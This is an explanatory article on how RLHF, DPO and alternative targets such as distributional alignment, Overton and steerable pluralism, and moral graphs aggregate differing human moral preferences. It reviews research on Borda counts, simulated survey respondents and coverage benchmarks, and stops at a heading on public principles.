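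Chatbot developers rarely estimate a preference vector for each person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores replies. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

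Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption behind both methods, called the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

The reward model predicts that a reply with a reward 1 point higher than another's will win 73% of the time, and one with a reward 3 points higher will win 95% of the time. It assigns each reply a single reward for everybody. When raters disagree, comparisons pooled without identifying the raters don't contain enough information for training to find the mean of their rewards.

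Two hypothetical populations choose between replies A and B. In the first, everyone prefers A by 0.10 points. In the second, 70% prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 3. The second population is adapted from an example in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025).

| | Share of comparisons A wins | Mean preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.10 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
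| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 3 | 52.6% | −0.20 |

The pooled data look the same, but A has the higher mean reward in the first population and B in the second. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that without information about the raters, no method can always learn how options rank by mean reward, even with unlimited data.

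Asking the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. In the first, everyone would waver between A and B, while in the second, 30% would choose B about 95% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result, that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more replies rather than pairwise comparisons. Such a ranking contains several comparisons by one person.

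Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can favor a majority's weak preference over a minority's strong one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need it.

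Aouad and colleagues work out how RLHF discounts strong preferences when utilities are linear and the differences between replies follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the reward model learns a weighted mean of the raters' preference vectors. If a rater has a probability $p$ of choosing one reply over another, that comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to her weight, which is 0.25 if she is undecided and about 0.01 if she is 99% certain.

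Their conclusion that RLHF ignores the most certain raters in the limit overstates what follows from their formula. As a rater's vector gets longer, its weight shrinks in proportion, so its influence levels off instead of vanishing. When all raters are certain and differences between replies are equally likely in every direction, RLHF learns the mean of vectors scaled to the same length. Feffer and colleagues studied this same average, so a 30% minority would again win 26% of disputes when the two groups' vectors are 90° apart and 12.5% when they are 150° apart.

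### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, RLHF ranks replies by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. In RLHF, a reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO learns to rank replies by the same rule.

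Suppose 100 people judge three replies to the user who asked whether a short story was good. Each person always chooses the reply with the higher utility for them.

| Reply | Utility for 60 people | Utility for 40 people | Mean utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 0 | **5.4** | 60% |
| Tactful | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **70%** |
| Evasive | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The blunt reply has the highest mean utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the tactful reply has the highest Borda count, because 40 people prefer it to the blunt reply and everyone prefers it to the evasive one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that Borda favours "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can seem like a "safe average", even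 without training specifically for safety.

The Borda winner also depends on which replies the raters see. If less than a fifth of the replies in the comparisons were evasive, the blunt reply would win, even though nobody's opinion and none of the mean utilities had changed.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in hypothetical comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. A fairly modest change in frequency was enough for half of the 306.

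In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The last answer, "not at all likely", had the highest mean utility. These results depend on a model that infers strength of preference from how many people in a group gave each answer, and nobody compared the answers in pairs. They show that the two rules can pick different answers given realistic patterns of opinion, but not how often this happens when people train chatbots.

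The way developers collect comparisons may matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority between each pair of replies if a single person labels each comparison. The blunt reply would then win in the example, but majorities also ignore how strong people's preferences are, so this still isn't a way to find the mean.

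Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count rewards misreporting. In the example, the 60 people who like the blunt reply best could make it win by pretending to prefer the evasive reply to the tactful one. The tactful reply would then win 40% of its comparisons instead of 70%, while the blunt reply would still win 60%.

### Repairs and how researchers have tested them

If a developer knows who made each comparison, the most direct fix is to train a separate reward model for each type of rater and average the models' scores. Shirali and colleagues recommend this when it is feasible, but it takes more training and storage. They also propose a less demanding correction that needs only pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person, which it uses to estimate how much raters disagree.

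Their third method asks one rater of every type to judge each pair of replies and keeps only the unanimous verdicts, which are enough to recover the mean. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one rater prefers $y$ to $z$ are $e^{r(y)-r(z)}$. The odds that all raters prefer $y$ rather than all preferring $z$ are the product of the individual odds. Multiplying the odds adds the differences in reward, so the unanimous verdicts show which reply has the higher total reward, and therefore the higher mean.

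The researchers tested this on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using unanimous verdicts raised the reward model's agreement with the true mean from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But unanimous verdicts become rare as disagreement grows. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method of this general kind that reliably finds the mean must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

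Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator works with anonymous comparisons. It is trained to predict only which of two replies more raters prefer, whereas ordinary training fits the percentage who prefer each. It recovers the ranking by mean utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every group whose views differ from the mean in one direction, an equally large group differs by the same amount in the other.

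The 70–30 population above isn't symmetric, so the sign estimator would also choose A. The method therefore doesn't protect a small group with unusually strong preferences, the kind of group RLHF most obviously fails.

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of survey answers from 200 real people and had it predict each person's preferences between replies. They fitted a preference vector to each simulated person and treated the mean of these vectors as the truth. Standard RLHF learned a vector 63° from the true mean, while the sign estimator's vector was 41° away. The sign estimator also disagreed with the true mean's choices less often, 8% of the time compared with about 12 or 13% for standard RLHF.

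Feffer and colleagues' formula gives a disagreement rate of 35% for an angle of 63° and 23% for an angle of 41°. The actual rates were much lower because differences between real replies aren't spread evenly in every direction. The shares of disputes calculated earlier are also only a rough guide to the share a minority would win in practice.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a sharper conflict, with 971 comparisons from 60 programmed raters in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. A single reward model matched 46.9% of the raters' choices. Sorting the raters into three clusters by their choices and training a model for each raised this to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

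The overall gain is large, and it makes sense that one model can't satisfy people who want opposite things. But the experiment compares one shared model with three separate ones, so it is evidence for personalisation, not for a better way to choose a shared target. It is also weak evidence that majorities crowd out minorities, because all three programmed groups were the same size, even though the paper calls one the majority and the other two minorities.

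The gap between groups may also be partly noise. The researchers tested the models on a quarter of the raters, which would leave roughly 80 comparisons per group. With so few, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine points between the highest and lowest scores of three groups, even if the models served all three equally well.

The advantage of simulated raters is that researchers know the true mean, which they can't observe directly in real people, and can check whether a method finds it. Simulations can show that a method fails under stated conditions, or that it works even when some of its assumptions are false, as the sign estimator did, but not how common those conditions are. Programmed raters disagree as much as the programmer decides, and a language model playing 200 people may make them more alike than real people are. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, the preferences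 of two simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points on average.

None of these three simulations was about moral disagreement. People who want shorter answers may accept a medium-length one, but people who disagree about euthanasia may not accept a compromise. In a more convincing test, real people would each make many moral comparisons, with each person's answers linked by an anonymous code. Researchers could estimate each person's preferences from half of their comparisons, then train one model on the pooled answers and another on the linked ones. The other half would show whose choices each model matched. The researchers would still have to decide how to compare strength of feeling between people before they could say which model was closer to the mean.

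## Matching the whole distribution of moral answers

Averages, majorities and nearest consistent profiles all turn many people's views into one set of answers. A developer could instead try to reproduce the disagreement, which researchers call distributional alignment. If 60% of people accept an act, the model would accept it in 60% of its answers and reject it in the rest. This is possible because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers test this by asking a question many times and counting the answers.

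### Measuring the match

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest measure is the difference between two shares. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compare the share of people who find the behaviour in dilemma $i$ acceptable with the share of the model's answers that do:

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|.$$

Suppose 60% of people accept an act. A model that always accepts it agrees with the majority, but the gap between its acceptance rate and people's is 0.4. If the model instead accepts the act 60% of the time, the gap is 0, although it then gives the less popular answer 40% of the time.

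With a rating scale, we need a measure that covers every possible answer. Total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the distribution of human answers. It ignores the size of each change, so answering "slightly wrong" instead of "not wrong" counts the same as answering "extremely wrong".

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, corrects this. Picture each set of answers as piles of earth, with one pile for each point on the scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it travels. If the scale has $K$ equally spaced answers and $F(k)$ is the share of answers at point $k$ or below, then

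$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{human}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|.$$

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives a survey question about spending more on education. About 54% of Americans called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, and 8% a lower priority, while 4% said the government should not do it. Suppose a model matches these shares except that 10% of all answers move from "top priority" to another answer. The total variation distance is 0.1 whichever answer they move to. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 if they move to the next answer and 0.3 if they move to the last.

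This measure also detects differences that comparing means would miss. In the earlier euthanasia example, where half of people answered 1 and half answered 10, a model that always answers 5.5 matches the mean exactly, but its Wasserstein distance from the population is 4.5. Like the mean, though, the measure assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

### How far models fall short

Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they behaved badly. Because the forum is probably in language models' training data, they had a language model rewrite each post and kept only the posts that it no longer recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

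OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that combined answers from different companies' models did slightly better, at 0.22. The gaps were small when nearly everyone agreed, but when people split almost evenly, they rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. At an even split, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gives its most common answer, usually "acceptable", 84% of the time.

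The models also gave a narrower set of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a larger test in 2026 found the same pattern. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas about matters such as empathy and assertiveness. For each dilemma, ten people chose between two courses of action, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times. Where people split evenly, the models' answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

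Using a different model wouldn't have helped much. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models in different families, the answers agreed at least 83% of the time, no matter how divided people were.

Some agreement is inevitable in small samples. If a model chose by tossing a fair coin, its more common answer would make up about 59% of 20 answers on average, and 62% of ten. Ten people can also split five to five by chance when the wider population leans one way. Both effects are far too small to explain 91% or 83%. But Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, so their figures don't show how often a model would have described both options without that instruction.

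People also disagree in cases with a clear majority. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared how people and eight models chose between two patients across 14 scenarios. Among people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

A related problem appears when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for many people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined four public datasets from such simulations. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little.

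| Dataset | Median ratio of simulated to real spread | Share of individual differences that the model's answers explain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies with one pool of participants | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Large survey of the same pool | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| Social science experiments | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| US political survey from 2016 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

A ratio of 0.49 means the simulated answers have only about a quarter of the real variance. The last column shows how well the model predicted how far each person's answer was above or below the question's average. Even in the political survey, where the spread was almost exactly right, the model explained only about a tenth of these differences. Matching the amount of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict who disagrees with whom.

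### What improves the match

One simple remedy is to ask the model how people would answer instead of sampling its own answers. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of asking about 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4. When they asked GPT-5 for a rating 500 times, the total variation distance from the human ratings averaged 0.54. When they asked it once to estimate the share of people who would choose each rating, that distance fell to 0.27, and the earth mover's distance fell from 1.10 to 0.61 points.

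The comparison is slightly unfair to sampling, because the researchers asked for the model's own rating when they sampled repeatedly but asked about people when they had it estimate the distribution. Their second test avoids this problem because, when sampling, they told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant. It used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. GPT-4.1's total variation distance from the pooled answers was 0.52 with sampling and 0.13 when it directly estimated the share of people giving each answer.

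GPT-4.1 could therefore estimate disagreement far better than its sampled answers suggested. A developer who wanted varied answers could have a model estimate the share of people who would give each answer, then use an ordinary random number generator to choose one in those proportions.

The best way of asking depends on the model. Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and by earth mover's distance these were further from the human answers than its repeated ratings were. Asking it for a mean and a standard deviation worked better. But Dillion and colleagues turned those two numbers into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, which can't show two opposed groups with few people between them.

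For each answer, Russo and colleagues instead drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people mention them when discussing the dilemma's topic, and told the model to judge by those values. This cut the average gap from 22 to 8 percentage points. Drawing from the six moral foundations didn't help, which suggests that the foundations are too broad to predict judgments of particular cases.

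On the most contested dilemmas, the reported error drops from 31 points to 5. The 5 looks too low, because with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model that accepted each act with exactly the right probability would miss by about 7 points on average by chance. Unless the contested dilemmas had many more judgments than the rest, something other than a better match must have contributed to the drop.

Developers can also train a model to match human shares. Ordinary training on majority answers rewards a model for putting all its probability on the majority's choice. Jo instead used the loss

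$$L = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log Q(v),$$

where $P(v)$ is the share of people who choose answer $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the model's probability of choosing it. If 60% of people say yes and the model says yes with probability $q$, the loss is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$. This is lowest when $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.6$.

Jo trained a very small model (one billion parameters) on about 70% of 1,506 Pew Research Center opinion questions. On questions it hadn't seen, its average Wasserstein distance from Americans' answers was 0.13. The untrained model's average was 0.22 across the whole set. Making the untrained model's answers more random by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so roughly half of the improvement could have come from less confident answers, without any new knowledge of what people think.

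To see how far the training carried over, Jo trained separate versions on single topics, such as religion, politics or the environment, and tested each on the other topics. Results improved for nearly every pairing of training and test topics, most of all when the two were related. For example, training on politics especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

As a side effect, the model trained on opinion questions did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its answers across the options even when only one was right. Another version, trained on open-ended answers from a game show, often stopped a joke before the punchline. A larger model might avoid these faults, but the first shows a real risk. Training a model to reproduce disagreement about moral questions such as euthanasia may also make it less accurate on questions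 with one right answer, such as arithmetic.

Training can also widen the spread of a model's answers without improving its predictions about individuals. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, training raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model captured less than half as much of people's question-specific views as it had before.

### Combinations of answers

Most of these tests check marginal distributions, the spread of answers to each question separately. A population also has a joint distribution, the spread of combinations of answers across questions, and a model can match every marginal while getting the combinations wrong.

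Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that answers each question independently, saying yes half the time, has a gap of zero from the population on each question. But a quarter of its answer pairs will be yes-no and another quarter no-yes, so half of the profiles it produces will match nobody in the population. If the population split the same way on ten questions, with half answering yes to all and half answering no to all, 99.8% of the model's profiles would match nobody.

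Some of the invented profiles may also be contradictory. In the original chatbot example, two-thirds of people said the reply was deceptive, two-thirds said helpful deception is wrong, and one-third said the reply was wrong. If a model answered each question separately with those probabilities, 48% of its profiles would be inconsistent. Its most common profile, at 30%, would be yes-yes-no, the same contradiction that results from taking the majority answer to each question.

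The solution in principle is for the model to pick one real person's profile at random and keep to it for the entire conversation, instead of drawing each answer separately. This is easy if a developer has people's complete answers to the relevant questions. For new questions, the model has to work out which answers the same person would tend to give, and recent studies suggest that models do this badly.

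Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey, with all the questions in one conversation, and then repeated the conversation. He calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions across conversations, did the same across human respondents, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. Between pairs of countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

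A version of the French model Mistral that explained its reasoning before answering came closest to Americans' answers on single questions. On that measure, it differed from Americans about as much as Western countries differ from one another. But its table of correlations was 1.62 away from theirs, further than any two countries in the comparison were from each other. Its answers were too strongly correlated. Part of this distance may be noise, since correlations from a limited number of conversations are imprecise.

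*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same rigidity in simulated Americans. The researchers gave three models the age, sex, race, education and politics of real respondents to three surveys. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. The simulated respondents followed their party, while most real people mix views from different camps. This pattern was most extreme in GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models.

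Bang and colleagues adjusted the models' answers to each question in one survey to match the share of people who gave each answer. Opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated as they should have been for one model and 2.4 times for another.

Making the answers more random weakens the correlations, but for the wrong reason. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later. With one of the models, simulated people given extra randomness or richer life stories were only 33 to 59% as consistent over time as real ones. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more liberal than their party on one particular issue. At the same level of consistency, this method brought the correlations closer to the human ones than any rival method did, though a second human sample was closer still.

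Models can also err in the other direction. A new kind of language model, known as a decision model, returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 of them on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. Averaged across respondents, the probabilities were much closer to the human distribution of answers to each question than answers rounded to a single point were. But 33 of 47 ordinary language models reproduced the correlations between questions better than any of the decision models did. This may be because a decision model gives separate probabilities for each question, with nothing linking one person's answers.

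They also tested a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that combines the real spread of answers to each question with the real correlations between questions. It scored 0.824 on their overall measure of similarity to the human sample, about the same as the best language model's 0.813. A developer who already has people's answers may therefore gain little from simulating them with a language model. But a copula can't simulate answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

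### Letting a random person decide

If a model matched the joint distribution perfectly and kept to one profile in each conversation, it would behave as if it had picked a member of the public at random and let that person decide. Feffer and colleagues discuss this rule, known as randomized dictatorship, which has advantages over averaging.

Matching the whole distribution of moral answers gives minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, however strongly they disagree with the majority. If an AI averages preference vectors instead, minorities win a smaller share of disputes the more they disagree.

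The rule also gives people a reason to answer honestly. Your answers make no difference unless the draw picks you, and if it does, the model does what you said, so you can't gain by exaggerating or by guessing what others will say. But an organised group could increase its influence by getting more of its members to take the survey.

Moral answers taken from one person drawn at random are always coherent if that person's answers are. The impossibility theorems don't exclude this method, because they rule out a fixed dictator, and here everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

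The price is that fewer people get the answer they want. If a share $p$ of people accept an act, a model that follows the majority agrees with the larger group every time. A model that matches the distribution agrees, on average, with a share

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

of the population. When 60% accept the act, this is 52%. When 90% do, it is 82%. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much it matters that the same people don't lose every time.

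The model's conduct would also be unpredictable. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, two users who asked it would get opposite answers 48% of the time. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have called random dictatorship "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. One of them, Richard Zeckhauser, doubted that it suits "momentous social decisions", which Feffer and colleagues suggest may include the ethics of self-driving cars.

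Choosing answers at random creates a further problem for chatbots, because users can ask again. If 10% of people would approve of a plan to deceive a relative, a user who asked for 20 independent answers would have an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. Persistent users could usually find the minority view, so its influence would no longer be proportional to the share of people who hold it. Choosing one person's views for each user and keeping them would prevent this, but that person's views would then determine everything the model told that user.

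Some of the sampled views would be cruel. If 2% of people think it is fine to humiliate a struggling employee, a model that gave advice on this in a million conversations would endorse it in about 20,000. Some of the 2% may have ticked the wrong box, and the model would repeat their mistakes too. A developer could exclude the worst answers, but would need a standard other than the survey to decide which ones to exclude.

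A system that makes many decisions can give minorities their share without leaving each decision to chance. In 100 disputes settled by separate random draws, a 30% minority would usually win between 25 and 35. A rule that kept count could give it exactly 30 and prevent long losing streaks. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests proportional rules for repeated decisions on data from the Moral Machine, but warns that the results don't justify automating moral reasoning. Proportional rules would also still let a minority with cruel views decide some cases.

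### Describing opinion and making decisions

The best argument for varied answers is that when one model advises millions of people and always takes the same side of an open question, it pushes them all in the same direction, as Taubenfeld and colleagues point out. They don't conclude that a model should draw its advice from the population's distribution, and they present their measure only as a diagnostic tool.

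Random answers would preserve variety across the public, but they wouldn't help any one user understand the disagreement. Someone who asks once gets one side of the argument and has no way of knowing that the next person will hear the other. If the model instead said that about 60% of people accept the act and 40% don't, every user would get the same answer and nobody would mistake a divided question for a settled one. Dillion and colleagues recommend something similar, since models can often tell which questions will divide people. (A model can also set out the competing views in one reply, which is a different kind of target.)

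Distributional alignment is therefore a good standard for describing opinion. A researcher piloting a survey needs simulated respondents who disagree as much as real ones and hold the same combinations of views. A voter may want to know how a ballot measure is likely to fare. In these cases, the answer should include even cruel views, since a model can report that 2% of people approve of humiliating an employee without advising anyone to do it. The developer still has to say whose opinions the model describes, because people who comment on a Reddit forum may judge differently from the wider public.

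Deciding is different, as the kidney scenarios show. A system that matched the human choices would give the kidney to the less popular patient about 17% of the time. If the more popular patient's family asked why, the true explanation would be that the system had randomly drawn a minority opinion. A lottery can be a fair way to choose between two patients with equally strong claims, because each should have the same chance. That reasoning doesn't depend on how many people prefer each patient.

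An even split in the answers also doesn't show whether individuals are undecided. Half of the respondents may be sure that the first patient should get the kidney and half sure that the second should, or everyone may be torn and pick one arbitrarily. A model that confidently chose each patient half the time would match the totals either way, but it would resemble the respondents only if they were sure. *Who Gets the Kidney?* separates these possibilities by adding a third option, such as flipping a coin. Models rarely chose it. Training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though not in quite the same cases as people.

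## Targets that keep several moral views in play

A chatbot with a pluralistic target accommodates several moral views. It might present them together in one reply, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or follow a procedure that people on different sides could accept. A chatbot that draws its moral answers at random, by contrast, gives each user only one side of a dispute.

Suppose 100 people rate assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient end their life, on the ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Sixty of them rate it 9, and the other 40 rate it 2. A user then asks a chatbot whether assisted dying is acceptable.

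| Target | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Mean profile | Rate it 6.2, a lukewarm approval that nobody expressed |
| Majority answer | Say that it is acceptable |
| Most representative respondent | Say that it is acceptable, and keep to that person's views on other questions |
| Distributional alignment | Say that it is acceptable in 60% of conversations and unacceptable in the rest |
| Overton pluralism | Set out the main views for and against in one reply |
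| Steerable pluralism | Answer as a Catholic or a libertarian would, if the user asks for that |
| Moral graph | Follow the values that people judged wisest for this kind of conversation |
| Public principles | Apply whatever written principles the public approved |
| Deference to reflection | Give the answer that people would reach after, say, a long and fair debate |

### Presenting the range or taking a side on request

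The terms Overton pluralism and steerable pluralism come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any question $x$ by defining the window $W(x)$ as the set of all reasonable answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply contains or combines every answer in $W(x)$.

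Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. Read literally, the definition includes a false belief about vaccines if enough people hold it. It may also exclude a careful moral argument that few people accept, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of reasonable answers creates false balance, and suggest that a response could include how much support each answer has.

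A good reply about assisted dying would need to include the different views within each side. Some supporters would allow it only for the terminally ill. Some opponents think killing is always wrong, while others worry that old or disabled patients would feel pressure to agree.

Steerable pluralism gives the model a second input, an attribute $a$, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a single value, and requires the reply to $x$ to reflect $a$ faithfully. A Catholic whose mother has asked for help to die may want to think about her request within the Church's teaching, and a survey of all reasonable opinions would be little help. To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues propose having people, or reward models trained for each attribute, score the replies for faithfulness.

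They also warn of stereotyping. A chatbot speaking "as a conservative" might be far more consistently conservative than most conservatives are, just as the simulated Americans in the last section followed their party more rigidly than real people do.

### How much of the range chatbots cover

Ordinary alignment training already moves chatbots some way towards Overton pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that a model's replies are longer after alignment training, and that a single reply combines information the model would previously have spread over several.

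Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested how well replies from eight language models represent people's differing views. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

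The researchers used these votes to sort people into opinion groups. A reply represents a group if its members give the reply an average rating of at least 4. For each question,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of groups the reply represents}}{\text{number of groups}},$$

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Gemma 3 lowest, but only Gemma's score was reliably different from the average. Even if a group counts as represented when any of the eight replies represents it, coverage is only 0.69. Giving larger groups more weight raises the models' average score to 0.48.

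The benchmark has no question on assisted dying, but it has one on the death penalty, where Poole-Dayan and colleagues found nine groups. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, representing six of them, but those six contained only 46% of the participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented two groups containing 3%. Only about 60 people answered each question, so that 3% was two people and each "group" was a single person, far smaller than the significant swaths of the population in the original definition. The weighted score better measures how many people feel represented, although a model can score well on it while neglecting small minorities.

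A perfect score may also be out of reach. Someone may think a reply describes her view fairly and still rate the reply 3 because it gave her opponents as much space. A balanced answer to a question with nine opinion groups could get a 3 from everyone and a coverage of zero.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would rate three later models' replies to the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, against 0.36 for o4-mini. The same method had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, so the smaller differences may mean little.

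Developers can train models to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 41.3 on one test after such training, compared with 23.2 when it was only prompted to include several perspectives. But the scores came from another model, which checked whether the reply implied each view on a list, and not from people who hold those views.

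Coverage can also depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's written answers into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's reply includes. Replies became less pluralistic when the user revealed their beliefs. A user who mentions that they oppose assisted dying may therefore get fewer of the arguments for it.

### A graph of wiser values

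In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject both averages and popular votes. They argue that different values matter in different situations, and that people's values improve as they learn. Averaging, they write, would pick out "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing that isn't merely a means to an end. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, looking for a place that suits an intimate conversation reflects what you care about, while checking that it is open is only a practical step. Their proposed target, a moral graph, is a network of such values. An arrow runs from one value to another if people judge the second to be wiser in a particular context.

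The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant considered a message to a chatbot from one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply, and summarised each participant's value on a card. It also wrote stories about characters who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second.

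The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for beating values that have beaten others. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their value didn't win. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top as more people took part.

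Part of this agreement comes from changing the question from what someone should decide to how to help her decide. One value participants proposed for the girl's message was helping her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. People on both sides of the abortion debate can accept that. A moral graph for assisted dying might similarly lead the chatbot to help a user talk to others who have cared for a dying parent, but it wouldn't settle whether the user's mother may have a doctor's help to die.

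The judgments of wisdom are also open to doubt. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed only because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. One check would be to give other participants an equally persuasive story for the reverse change.

Participants also endorsed values from other people's scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers see this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But the values could also be so general that they fit a question about abortion and one about homework equally well.

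### Public principles and reflection

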